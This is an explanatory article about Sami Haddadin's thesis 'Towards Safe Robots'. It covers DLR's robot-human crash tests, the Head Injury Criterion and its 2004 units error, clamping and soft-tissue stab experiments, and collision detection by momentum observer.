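# Sami Haddadin's "Towards Safe Robots: Approaching Asimov's 1st Law": robot crash tests, injury limits and the meaning of a safe robot

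## Robot safety before the thesis, and what Haddadin took from Asimov's First Law

Sami Haddadin's *Towards Safe Robots* (2011), subtitled *Approaching Asimov's 1st Law*, is a doctoral dissertation about the injuries a robot arm can cause when it touches a person and how to limit them through design and control. The subtitle refers to a rule in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that a robot may not harm a human being. Haddadin took his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University but did the research at the Institute of Robotics and Mechatronics at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, in Oberpfaffenhofen near Munich. He later co-founded the robot maker Franka Emika and directed a robotics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Springer published the monograph under the same title in 2013, with a copyright date of 2014, the year citations usually give.

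In the abstract of *Towards Safe Robots*, Haddadin asks, "How to ensure safety in human-robot coexistence?" He writes that advanced robots with many sensors had until then mostly stayed in laboratories, and that hardly anyone had defined safety requirements for machines that share a space with people. The question had become practical because companies were investing in the first commercial service robots. Engineers call the field physical human-robot interaction, which covers any work in which a person and a robot share a space and may touch, on purpose or by accident.

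Most of the experiments used the DLR Lightweight Robot III, or LWR-III. It weighs 14 kg, reaches 1.1 m, has seven joints and can lift roughly its own weight. Each joint contains a torque sensor, so the arm can detect a push anywhere along its structure. The sensors and gears also flex slightly under load, which makes the joints moderately springy. DLR built the arm for direct contact with people, and the German manufacturer KUKA turned it into a commercial product.

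Haddadin begins the book with control methods that make such an arm yield to a push and detect a collision from its own joint measurements. He then takes ways of grading injuries from biomechanics and forensic medicine, and applies them in crash tests with dummies and in experiments with sharp tools. Later chapters cover avoiding contact altogether, a robotic co-worker for factories, robot football and joints with built-in springs. The last chapter before the conclusion contains proposals for new safety standards.

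### Fences, and the first rules for working without them

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind barriers. The early hydraulic machines were large and powerful, and their controls were simple and not very reliable, so manufacturers and users caged them off, according to *Safety of Industrial Robots* (Fryman and Matthias, 2012). The cages protected people outside them, but maintenance and set-up required people to go in. Although standards writers gradually paid more attention to these tasks, the first international robot safety standard, ISO 10218 (1992), still relied on keeping the moving robot out of reach.

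The case for fencing off robots weakened as electric drives and better electronics made them easier to control. Manufacturers also wanted to use robots in places where a fenced cell took up too much floor space or where a person had to do part of the job. In 2006 the International Organization for Standardization issued a new version of ISO 10218, which for the first time set conditions for collaborative operation, with a person inside the robot's workspace.

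Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, the journal paper that contains much of the thesis's injury research, report those conditions as three alternatives, of which a robot always had to meet at least one:

- a speed of no more than 0.25 m/s at the flange (the plate that holds the tool) or at the tool centre point (the working point of the tool);
- a dynamic power of no more than 80 W;
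- a static force of no more than 150 N.

These limits are low; a dropped object passes 0.25 m/s after falling about three millimetres. Haddadin and colleagues called the requirements "unnecessarily restrictive and overly undifferentiated". They estimated that the limits on force and speed were conservative by more than a factor of ten, compared with about a factor of two for the limits they derived from data on bone fractures. They concluded that nobody had based the requirements on biomechanics. They did see a rationale for them, since a slow robot gives people time to get out of the way, and where people cannot, very low force and power rule out almost any risk. But the requirements also made the robot too slow to be of much use.

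Another complaint was that the same three limits applied whether the robot carried a padded gripper or a knife, and whether the person could step back or stood against a wall. The 2009 paper already notes that some tools would call for lower thresholds than the standard set. In the book's chapter *Considerations for New Robot Standards* (2014), Haddadin writes more generally that the limits are often too conservative and in other situations not conservative enough. They can be too lenient partly because the conditions are joined by "or". On the rule as reported, a heavy robot moving at 0.2 m/s complies through its speed alone, however hard it can press, and the low speed does little to protect a person pinned against a table.

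The committee had little to go on. Fryman and Matthias explain that standards usually record established practice, but human-robot collaboration had none, so experts had to develop the knowledge and the text together. Even in 2012, Fryman and Matthias described the biomechanical data as very scant. Haddadin and his co-authors also found very little published on injuries caused by robots. One of their few sources was a 2004 report by the United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, in which most of the recorded injuries involved a clamped body part.

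### Three measures borrowed from mechanics and car safety

Judging whether a limit is too strict requires a way to relate a robot's motion to the severity of an injury. Haddadin's work uses the same three quantities for this in all the experiments.

Reflected inertia is the mass that an arm presents at the point and in the direction of contact. It can differ greatly from what the arm weighs. A uniform door, pushed at its free edge, resists like a loose object of one third of its weight, because most of the door lies nearer the hinge and moves less than the edge does. Pushed halfway to the hinge, the same door resists like an object one third heavier than itself. A robot arm is a chain of such hinged parts, and for an arm in joint position *q*, struck in the direction of a unit vector *u*, the reflected inertia is

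$$m_u(q) = \frac{1}{u^{T} J(q)\, M(q)^{-1} J(q)^{T} u}$$

Here *M* is the arm's inertia matrix, expressed at the joints, and *J* (the Jacobian) converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change as the arm bends, so the same robot has a higher reflected inertia in some postures than in others. The motors add to it too, because gearing multiplies a rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. In the posture DLR chose for its head impacts, the 14 kg LWR-III had a reflected inertia of about 4 kg. The figure was 67 kg for a 235 kg KUKA industrial robot and 1,870 kg for a 2,350 kg one.

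Doctors use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, or AIS, to grade a patient's injuries. It has seven levels, from 0 for no injury through 1 for minor and 3 for serious to 6 for fatal. A crash-test dummy has no injuries to grade, so car safety engineers measure forces, accelerations or deflections in the dummy and use statistical tables to convert them into the probability of reaching a given level.

For the head the best-known measurement of this kind is the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC, which goes back to a 1971 paper by John Versace. Its definition is

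$$\mathrm{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

where *a* is the acceleration of the head in multiples of *g*, the acceleration of gravity, and time is in seconds. One takes a stretch of the recording, averages the acceleration over it, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the length of the stretch. The HIC is the highest value that any stretch yields, usually with a cap of 36 milliseconds on its length. Because of the exponent, violence counts for more than duration: a blow that lasts twice as long scores twice as high, while one with twice the acceleration scores almost six times as high. On the European car-testing scale that Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, applied to robots, a HIC of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of an injury of AIS 3 or worse,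 and a HIC of 1,000 to a 20% chance.

### The units error of 2004

Two studies brought this criterion into robotics in 2004, before DLR did. One was by Antonio Bicchi and Giovanni Tonietti of the University of Pisa, the other by Michael Zinn and colleagues at Stanford University. Both groups examined a rigid robot striking a freely movable head at 1 to 2 m/s and proposed arms with springy joints as a remedy. They reasoned that a spring between motor and link keeps the motor's inertia out of the collision, so that only the link's mass hits the person.

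Both also made the same mistake. As Haddadin and colleagues note in a footnote, they entered the acceleration in metres per second squared, where the formula calls for multiples of *g*. One *g* is 9.81 m/s², so every acceleration went in 9.81 times too large, and the exponent did the rest:

$$9.81^{2.5} \approx 301$$

A head that undergoes a steady 20 *g* for 10 milliseconds has a correct HIC of 0.01 × 20^2.5, or about 18, which is well within the harmless range. Using 196.2 m/s² instead of 20 *g* gives about 5,400, more than five times the score of 1,000 that corresponds to a one-in-five chance of serious injury. With the same error, an impact with a true score of only 3.3 would have come out at 1,000.

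The factor is the same for every impact, so the mistake doesn't affect comparisons between two designs. If one joint halves the HIC of another, it does so in either unit. But the mistake invalidates any comparison with the car industry's thresholds, which give the number its medical meaning. In the simplest model of a collision, the contact behaves like a linear spring. The acceleration of the head is then proportional to the impact speed and the duration stays the same, so HIC grows with speed to the power 2.5. A designer who chose a top speed to keep the inflated score under a fixed ceiling would set it 9.81 times lower than the ceiling allows, for example at about 0.2 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

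The DLR group says it published the first correction, in two 2007 papers. *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) reported the first crash tests, in which the LWR-III scored very low on the corrected scale. The other paper was *Approaching Asimov's 1st Law*. Bicchi and co-authors published their correction in 2008, as did another group.

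### From a conference video to a book title

Asimov introduced his laws of robotics in stories of the early 1940s, with help from the editor John W. Campbell, according to GlobalSpec's *Robot Designed To Break First Law* (2007), a short item on Haddadin's tests. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" and also may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First.

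DLR first used the phrase in March 2007, when Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) presented the video *Approaching Asimov's 1st Law* at the Conference on Human-Robot Interaction in Washington, in a series called "HRI Caught on Film". The video covered the LWR-III's crash tests at the German Automobile Club and deliberate collisions between the arm and a human volunteer. Later that year, DLR showed a sequel, *Approaching Asimov's 1st Law II*, at a workshop of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference. In it, robots weighing between 15 and 2,500 kg struck a mechanical model of a human head. Haddadin kept the phrase as the subtitle of his 2011 dissertation and the 2013 book.

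Asimov appears only briefly in the technical papers. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin and colleagues credit him with noting early on that safety has priority when robots are close to humans. The 2009 journal paper repeats the point and cites Asimov's 1954 novel *The Caves of Steel*. Neither passage quotes the First Law or mentions inaction. But the researchers' requirement in the abstract of the 2007 crash-test paper, that a robot must "under no circumstances pose a threat" to its operator, is unconditional, like the law.

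DLR's titles refer only to Asimov's First Law, but journalists drew the parallel more broadly. *Real-life robots obey Asimov's laws* (2008) was a news item about PHRIENDS, a European research project that helped to fund the 2009 paper. It presented the project's technology as a way to make robots both harmless and obedient, which brings in the Second Law as well.

Haddadin's thesis covers one part of the First Law, injury from physical contact with the robot's arm or its tool: blunt blows, clamping, stabs and cuts. In the 2009 paper, he and his co-authors mention electrical hazards and human error as other aspects of safety but do not study them. They also leave to later research the injuries a person may suffer by falling after the robot strikes them. The thesis does not cover other kinds of harm, such as financial loss or distress.

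The First Law's clause on inaction has no direct counterpart in the thesis. Asimov's robots must step in when a person is in danger from any cause, such as a fire or another human. The closest methods in the thesis make the arm steer around a person, or stop and retreat after hitting one. They address only harm from the arm's own motion.

To follow the First Law, a robot must recognise a human being, foresee what would hurt that person and choose its actions accordingly. Many of Asimov's plots depend on how a robot understands harm. In DLR's experiments, the researchers work out what causes harm from fracture data, dummies and forensic medicine, and turn their findings into limits on speed, force and mass. The arm itself estimates the external torque on its joints and reacts when the estimate crosses a threshold. For their worst cases, Haddadin and colleagues rely even less on the robot,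 which may be moving at full speed because of a malfunction, and they assume the person does not see it coming. How badly the person is hurt then depends on the speed, reflected inertia and shape of the part that hits, and on whether the body has room to move away.

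## Crash tests of blunt impacts and clamping, 2007 to 2009

DLR ran its first crash tests at the test centre of the German automobile club, the ADAC. The LWR-III arm struck a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, which has sensors in its head, neck and chest. The arm carried a 1 kg impactor with force and acceleration sensors. The researchers chose a posture that combined high speed with a fairly large reflected inertia, about 4 kg, and ran impacts at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. Haddadin and colleagues tested only unexpected frontal impacts and left out sharp edges.

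The ADAC calculated the injury indices by the rules of Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, which marks very low injury in green. Every index for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the green band. Haddadin and colleagues write that this surprised the DLR team and other roboticists, but not the ADAC's staff. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s, five times the speed of the fastest dummy impact. HIC grows with speed to the power 2.5, so at a fifth of the speed it is about 56 times lower.

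The researchers then replaced the dummy with a human volunteer. The arm struck the volunteer's chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and the head at up to 1.5 m/s. The researchers programmed the arm to continue on its path even after detecting the collision, so only the brakes could stop it, and these engaged only once the load on the joints exceeded their limits. They observed no injury. Haddadin and colleagues present the experiment as "the ultimate proof" of an extremely low risk. That is too strong, because a test on one volunteer provides little evidence about children or frail people, and the blows to the head were slower than the fastest ones to the dummy. But the result agrees with the dummy's low scores.

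### Why faster reactions and softer joints made no difference

In the recorded 2 m/s impact on the dummy's head, the contact force rises and falls within 6 to 10 milliseconds. The torque in the arm's joint begins to rise only when this peak is almost over, because the arm's inertia and the flexible joint delay the shock. During the few milliseconds that determine the HIC, the link in effect strikes the head without the motor behind it.

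The researchers tried to soften the impact by making the arm react to the collision. In some trials the arm's normal collision detection triggered the reaction, and in others the trigger was the accelerometer in the impactor, which registers contact almost at once. In one of the reactions, the arm switched within a millisecond from following its path to yielding. The injury indices were the same as with no reaction, because the motors could not take the energy out of the arm fast enough. Stopping 4 kg from 2 m/s within 8 milliseconds takes an average force of 1,000 N, about seven times the weight that the LWR-III can lift.

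Springy joints, which Bicchi and Tonietti, and also Zinn's group, had proposed, did no better in simulation. When Haddadin and colleagues lowered the stiffness of the LWR-III's joints in steps, the HIC was 28.8 for all three values. The spring force in the joint built up only when the arm had nearly lost contact with the head, so the spring's stiffness made no difference. The slight flexibility of the arm's gears and torque sensors already kept the motor's inertia out of the impact.

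Softer joints might still reduce the impact force in a stiff, heavy industrial robot, which lacks the LWR-III's flexibility, or in a blow to a softer part of the body, such as the arm, where the impact lasts longer. But the springs in these joints can also store energy and release it during a movement, which lets the link move faster than its motor could drive it. Since speed matters most in a hard impact, Haddadin and colleagues conclude that a compliant joint running at full speed may be more dangerous than a stiff one.

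The robot itself does benefit from softer joints and quick reactions. At 1 m/s and above, the impacts loaded the LWR-III's joints beyond their specified maximum for several milliseconds. The load on the joints arrives later and lasts longer than the force on the head, so there is time to reduce it.

### Why extra mass stops mattering in a free impact

Haddadin and colleagues also simulated blows to a freely movable head by robots of up to 500 kg. At each speed, the HIC rose with the robot's mass and then levelled off. They had not expected this, because a massive robot seems inherently dangerous. Their explanation is that being hit by an enormously heavy robot at 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) is nearly the same as running into a wall at that speed.

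A simple model makes the argument exact. A robot of reflected inertia *M_R* meets a head of mass *M_H* at relative speed *v*, and the contact between them acts as a linear spring of stiffness *K*. The relative motion of two masses joined by a spring is the same as that of a single mass on the spring, with the value

$$\mu = \frac{M_R M_H}{M_R + M_H}$$

At the moment of greatest compression, robot and head move at the same speed, and the spring holds all the energy of their relative motion. Setting ½*μv*² equal to ½*Kx*² gives the compression *x*, and multiplying it by *K* gives the peak force:

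$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{K\,\frac{M_R M_H}{M_R + M_H}}$$

As *M_R* grows without limit, *μ* approaches *M_H*, and the force approaches *v*√(*K M_H*). The robot's mass has dropped out. Dividing the peak force by this ceiling leaves

$$\frac{F_{\max}}{F_{\text{ceiling}}} = \sqrt{\frac{M_R}{M_R + M_H}}$$

The share of the greatest possible force that a robot produces doesn't depend on the speed or on how stiff the contact is. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that a reflected inertia of about 17 kg produces 90% of that force, which corresponds to a head of about 4 kg. For the same head, the LWR-III, with a reflected inertia of 4 kg, produces 71%, a robot with 67 kg produces 97%, and one with 1,870 kg produces 99.9%. The heaviest of these has 28 times the reflected inertia of the 67 kg robot but produces less than 3% more force.

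Padding, by contrast, reduces the force, and Haddadin and colleagues recommend a soft covering. According to the formula, a cover that makes the contact four times softer halves the peak force.

In the model, the head moves as if detached from the body during those few milliseconds. Later dummy tests supported this assumption along the direction of the blow, where the chest reached its greatest acceleration several milliseconds after the head. The vertical delay was only about a millisecond, which the researchers attributed to the dummy's neck being much stiffer than a human's.

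### Tests with industrial robots

DLR tested the levelling-off with three KUKA robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg. *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) explains that a single impact on a certified dummy cost up to 1,000 euros. The team therefore built a simplified head that reproduced the HIC values and contact forces of the Hybrid III dummy.

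At speeds up to 2 m/s, the measured HIC values of the 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots hardly differed, and they levelled off below the simulated curve. The probability of an injury of AIS 3 or worse was at most about 0.15%. The 54 kg robot produced even lower HIC values than the LWR-III, but only because its tool mount broke away on contact, leaving 1.4 kg to take part in the collision.

The team then ran the largest robot faster and measured a HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, the robot's full joint speed. These scores correspond to a 1.2% and a 3.6% chance of an injury of AIS 3 or worse, and both are well below 650, the upper limit of Euro NCAP's lowest injury band. The ratio between the two scores is 1.82, close to the 1.84 predicted by the spring model.

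For their video, the researchers also had the 2,350 kg robot kick a football at maximum joint speed. The ball landed 2 m away, and a person had to kick slowly and carefully to match that distance.

In 2009 the group published further tests with the ADAC's standard equipment, including tests of the two heavier KUKA robots against a real Hybrid III. *The “DLR Crash Report”* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2009) confirms that the HIC levels off and stays very low up to 2 m/s. At 4.2 m/s, however, the 235 kg robot scored slightly above the limit of the lowest band. Scaling up the earlier score of 246 gives only about 340 for that speed, so either the spring model or the simplified head underestimates the faster impacts.

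After hitting the head, a very heavy robot barely slows and pushes the head along while the trunk lags behind. This bends the neck and produces a second peak in the force on it. Up to 2 m/s, the team found no significant neck injury by the car industry's criteria, but above 4 m/s the neck forces reached the highest injury band. The neck results are weaker evidence than the head results, because the Hybrid III dummy's stiff neck predicts human neck injury only to a limited extent.

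### Facial fractures and the dispute over HIC

A person can be injured even when the HIC is low. In all the impact experiments, the contact forces were in the kilonewton range, enough to break some bones of the face and skull. Haddadin and colleagues therefore simulated fractures, using the stiffest contact they could find in the medical literature as a worst case. With a heavy robot, a speed of only 0.5 to 1 m/s was enough to fracture any bone they considered except the forehead, which withstood impacts up to about 2 m/s.

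The upper jaw is a good example because the formula for the peak force reproduces the result. It has an assumed stiffness of 100,000 N/m and breaks at 660 N. A very heavy robot striking a free 4 kg head there at 1 m/s produces about 630 N, almost enough to break the bone. Yet the head's acceleration peaks at about 16 *g* and the contact lasts about 20 milliseconds, so the HIC cannot exceed about 21, which is about a thirtieth of the limit for very low injury.

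These fracture estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The simulation predicts that a 2 m/s impact on the forehead with an energy of 10 J produces a force of 4.4 kN and a fracture. In drop tests with cadaver heads, fractures usually did not occur below 50 J, although other researchers found them at 37 J. Haddadin and colleagues attribute the difference to their stiffness value, which ignores how slowly the force builds up at the start of a real impact. But a force of only 2 to 3 kN can break the forehead if the contact area is small. A broken facial bone does not always count as a serious injury on the medical scale.

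The researchers concluded that HIC is not an appropriate measure for robots that work with people, for two reasons. First, DLR argues in *Safe Robots* (2007) that no robot exceeds the criterion's critical thresholds, because robots move much more slowly than cars. Second, the criterion's developers wanted to separate life-threatening head injuries from the rest, so its conversion table does little to distinguish between a bruise, a cut and a cracked cheekbone, the likely results of a free impact by a robot.

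Haddadin and colleagues proposed contact force as the better indicator for fractures. In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics of Human-Robot Collisions*, Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011) later objected that criteria based on force, like those based on head acceleration, indicate severe injury but leave out bruises and cuts.

Correctly calculated HIC values were still the evidence that a blunt blow to a head that is free to move is very unlikely to threaten life at up to 2 m/s, whatever the robot weighs. But a low score does not prove that a robot is safe to touch. Haddadin and colleagues expected HIC to become useful in robot football, where robots would need speeds closer to those of car crash tests to compete with humans.

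### The chest and the trapped body

The reassuring result about robot mass applies to the head, which is light and hard. The chest is softer and belongs to a much heavier part of the body. In the 2009 tests, a free impact by the 2,350 kg robot on the dummy's chest lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head. During that time, the trunk's inertia holds it back while the robot continues to press. Assuming a 40 kg trunk, the formula gives only 30% of the greatest possible force for the LWR-III and 79% for a robot with 67 kg of reflected inertia, so extra mass matters over a much wider range than it does for the head.

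At 2 m/s, chest compression from the largest robot crossed from the "very low" into the "low" injury band. At their top speeds of about 4 m/s, both heavy robots caused "very high" compression, which Haddadin and colleagues describe as potentially lethal even though nothing held the dummy in place. They concluded that, leaving aside the head's peak acceleration, the chest was the most critical target in a free impact with a heavy robot. This is hard to reconcile with the journal paper of the same year, which calls free chest impacts at up to 2 m/s even less dangerous than head impacts.

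The team also placed a barrier that obstructed the dummy's trunk. Raising the barrier from 80 to 160 mm nearly doubled the compression force on the neck, from 670 to 1,296 N. A second collision occurred because the dummy could no longer move away from the robot fast enough. The team could not determine how high a barrier has to be before such an impact becomes lethal.

For a person who is pinned completely, the evidence from these years is mostly simulated. Fixing the head in place is equivalent to making *M_H* infinite in the spring model, and the peak force becomes

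$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{K M_R}$$

The force now has no upper limit and grows with the square root of the robot's reflected inertia. For the upper jaw at 2 m/s, this gives about 1.3, 2.2, 5.2 and 27 kN for the four robots. Haddadin and colleagues simulated each robot braking as hard as it could until contact ended, and found forces of 1.2, 2.2, 5.1 and 23.6 kN. The simulated force for the largest robot is presumably lower because its contact lasts longer, which gives the braking more time to act.

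| Robot's weight | Reflected inertia | Free head: share of greatest possible force (calculated) | Clamped upper jaw: force at 2 m/s (simulated) | Clamped chest: compression at 2 m/s (simulated) | Chest injury, AIS (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg (LWR-III) | 4 kg | 71% | 1.2 kN | 14 mm | 0 |
| 54 kg, without breakaway mount | 12 kg | 87% | 2.2 kN | 31 mm | 0 |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 5.1 kN | 66–67 mm | 2 |
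| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 99.9% | 23.6 kN | 228–245 mm | 6 |

The largest robot produces about 1.4 times the force of the LWR-III in a free impact on the head, but about 20 times as much on a clamped jaw. The figure for its chest compression is close to the full depth of an adult's body, so it indicates fatal crushing rather than a precise distance.

All four robots, including the LWR-III, break the clamped jaw at 2 m/s. The simulated force on a clamped forehead is 3.5 kN for the LWR-III, which does not fracture the bone, and between 6.9 and 86.3 kN for the others, which does. The model does not cover what happens after a fracture, when the robot meets much less resistance and can cause further, sometimes fatal, injury.

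At 1 m/s, the LWR-III's simulated force on the clamped jaw falls to 0.6 kN, just below the fracture limit of 0.66 kN. Haddadin and colleagues consider that speed safe, but they note that cadaver data vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people.

DLR also filmed a clamping demonstration in which the 235 kg robot crushed a coconut that breaks at roughly the same force as a human forehead. In the free impacts, the same robot had produced almost the same HIC as one ten times its weight, a value considered very low. A heavy robot needs a long distance to brake, and its strong motors can keep pressing on a person who has no room to move away.

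Accidents with ordinary industrial robots are often fatal. In *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) suspected that clamping was largely to blame. Their main recommendation to designers was to make robots lighter.

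## Collision detection, sharp tools and speed limits based on injury, 2007 to 2014

A lighter robot hits less hard, but its motors can still press on a trapped person or push a blade into soft tissue. In both cases the force builds much more slowly than in a blow to the head, so the arm has time to stop or retreat if it detects the contact, which can occur anywhere along its length. DLR's method uses the sensors in the joints, so the arm needs no touch-sensitive skin.

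### The momentum observer

The method goes back to papers that Alessandro De Luca, of Sapienza University in Rome, and R. Mattone published in 2004 and 2005. They treated a collision like a motor fault, because both appear as a torque that the controller did not command. De Luca and the DLR group implemented the method on the LWR-III in 2006. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) derive it in *Robot Collisions*, where they call it the momentum observer.

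An arm's momentum changes only when forces act on it, and the controller can calculate most of these forces. Sensors measure the torque each joint transmits, and a model of the arm gives the effects of gravity and of the moving links on one another. Any remaining change in momentum must come from an external force.

The momentum is *p* = *M*(*q*)*q̇*, where *q* stands for the joint positions, *q̇* for the joint speeds and *M* for the arm's inertia matrix. It has one component for each joint, so seven for the LWR-III, and it changes at the rate

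$$\dot p = \tau_J - \beta(q,\dot q) + \tau_{ext}$$

Here *τ_J* is the measured joint torque, *β* collects the terms for gravity and for the links' effects on one another, and *τ_ext* is the torque that an outside contact produces at the joints. The observer adds up the known terms over time and compares the result with the momentum calculated from the arm's actual motion:

$$r(t) = K_O\left[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau_J - \beta(q,\dot q) + r\right) ds\right]$$

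The integral, in which *s* is time, is the predicted change in momentum since the start. The result *r*, called the residual, is the gap between the actual and the predicted change, multiplied by a gain *K_O*, a positive number that engineers choose for each joint. Because *r* also appears inside the integral, the prediction includes any outside torque already detected, and the residual settles at a value instead of growing for as long as the contact lasts. Differentiating the equation and inserting the expression for *ṗ* leaves

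$$\dot r = K_O\,(\tau_{ext} - r)$$

The residual therefore follows the outside torque with a short delay. If a person leans on the arm with a constant force, *r* reaches 63% of the resulting torque after 1/*K_O* seconds and 95% after three times as long. With a gain of 100 per second, these times are 10 and 30 milliseconds. A higher gain shortens the delay but lets more sensor noise through.

Other detection methods need the joint accelerations, which a controller can obtain only by differentiating the measured positions twice, and this amplifies noise. Another approach assumes that the arm follows its planned path precisely, but this assumption fails when the control is soft. The momentum observer avoids both problems and works even when the arm is still. On the LWR-III, the torque sensors sit behind the gears, so friction in the motors and gears hardly affects the calculation. The residual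 also indicates which part of the arm was hit. For example, a push on the fourth link produces torque in the first four joints and none in the joints beyond it.

The residual is never zero in practice, because the model of the arm contains errors and the sensors are noisy. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues set the threshold at 10% of each joint's maximum torque in *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), and mentioned that newer versions could work with 3 to 5%. A lower threshold catches lighter contacts but risks false alarms. The researchers halved the original threshold by filtering out slow changes in the signal, because model errors vary more slowly than impacts. The filtered signal misses gradual pushes, but the unfiltered residual can run alongside it to detect them.

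### Stopping, yielding and retreating

DLR compared several collision reactions by having the LWR-III hit a spring-mounted sled, which roughly imitated a human arm, at 0.4 m/s. No reaction reduced the first force peak, which had passed within 25 milliseconds. After that, a robot that stopped or retreated travelled only 10 to 12 mm further. A robot that switched to yielding moved further but smoothly reduced the force to zero in less than 400 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues recommended retreating first and then yielding.

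In tests with a volunteer, the robot arm struck the person's chest at 0.7 m/s and detected the contact within about 14 milliseconds. The robot's reaction kept the force below about 75 N and ended it within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded the 150 N limit in ISO 10218. In a blow to an outstretched arm at 1.5 m/s, detection again came too late to reduce the first peak in force but removed the push that followed. The chest tolerates at least 1,150 N, so the volunteer was in little danger even when the robot did not react, and neither result shows that detection prevented an injury.

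The benefit of detection is clearer in the dummy's neck. Without detection, the arm kept pushing after a slow (0.2 m/s) head impact, and the bending force on the neck rose steadily. With detection, the force fell after the impact. As in the faster head impacts described above, the collision was over too soon for the robot to react, so the benefit came from stopping the arm from pushing afterwards.

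A robot that stops at every touch would be of little use to someone who wants to guide it by hand. DLR therefore added a milder response, in which a push slows the clock that governs the arm's movement, so the arm stays on its planned path but moves more slowly. Pushing hard enough stops the arm, pushing half as hard halves its speed, and pushing harder than is needed to stop it sends it back along the same path. Only when the outside torque exceeds a higher limit does the controller treat the contact as an accident and switch to one of the other reactions.

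### Slow clamping near full stretch

Detection matters more when a person is trapped, because even a light arm can then exert a very large force. The danger is greatest when the arm is nearly straight, since a large turn of the elbow then moves the hand only slightly. Ignoring friction, torque times rotation equals force times distance, so if the same turn moves the hand a tenth as far, the hand presses ten times as hard at the same torque. At full stretch, which engineers call a singularity, the force is in theory unlimited.

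The arm passes through full stretch when it changes from "elbow up" to "elbow down". DLR demonstrated this movement in a 2007 video about an LWR-III pressing on a clamped head. The hand moves slowly near full stretch, so the head hardly accelerates, and an acceleration-based measure such as the HIC does not indicate the risk of a fracture.

In their 2009 journal paper, Haddadin and colleagues calculated the risk to the upper jaw, again assuming that it breaks at 660 N and has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. At these values, the bone breaks once the robot's hand has pressed it in by 6.6 mm. A rigid robot without collision detection is strong enough to do this if its hand first touches the jaw inside the dangerous zone, which begins more than 27 cm before the arm is fully stretched.

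With a detection threshold of 10% of maximum torque, the hand can exert only a tenth of its maximum force before the arm reacts, and the dangerous zone shrinks to about 2 cm. This calculation assumes the arm stops instantly, so the researchers also simulated the LWR-III with its slightly springy joints, moving at its full joint speed of 120 degrees per second. They set the threshold at 2%, the lowest they could then achieve, and had the arm retreat to 5 cm short of full stretch after detecting a contact. The force stayed below 660 N even with the head only 16 mm from the fully stretched position.

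A simpler precaution is to program the arm never to straighten completely, which Haddadin and colleagues say hardly limits its usual tasks. They still wanted collision detection as a safeguard, because a person who shares a changing workspace with a robot can end up in an unexpected position. The evidence that detection works in this case comes from simulation, using a bone strength taken from adult cadavers.

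### Knives, scalpels and screwdrivers

A robot in a kitchen or workshop has to hold tools, so it might injure a person in ways other than blunt contact. DLR first reported experiments on biological tissue in a 2008 workshop paper, *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot*. In its abstract, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) describe the results as, to their knowledge, the first of their kind in robotics. *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2010) added an analysis of biomechanical and forensic data, and a longer magazine article followed in December 2011.

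Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues used a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011). There was no standard set of tools for such tests, so they chose household objects of varying sharpness. They took each tool out of its handle and glued it into a rigid mounting, because a handle that gave way slightly would have reduced the force. A sensor in the robot's wrist recorded the contact force, but the collision detection used only measurements from the joints.

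In the first test, the arm drove the kitchen knife towards a point 8 cm inside a block of silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed that ISO 10218 recommended for collaborative robots. When the robot did not react to the contact, the blade went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N. This exceeded the separate force limit of 150 N, but the robot still satisfied the standard because its speed met one of the three conditions and only one was required. Although silicone is not flesh, the test supports the complaint that the standard could be too lenient as well as too strict.

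The same figures explain why detection has a better chance against a knife than against a hard blow. Moving 35 mm at 0.25 m/s takes at least 140 milliseconds, ten times as long as the arm needed to detect the chest impact. The final depth depends on how far the blade travels before detection and how far it travels while the arm brakes:

$$d \approx v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t_d* the time until detection and *a* the deceleration. If detection took 14 milliseconds, as it did for the chest, the blade would travel 3.5 mm at 0.25 m/s and 28 mm at 2 m/s before the robot began to brake. The real delay depends on the tool, since a sharper one meets less resistance and so the torque at the joints rises more slowly. Whether a person would survive a wound of a given depth depends on what lies beneath the skin, so the chapter on sharp contact in *Towards Safe Robots* covers both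 the depth of vital organs and the robot's braking distance.

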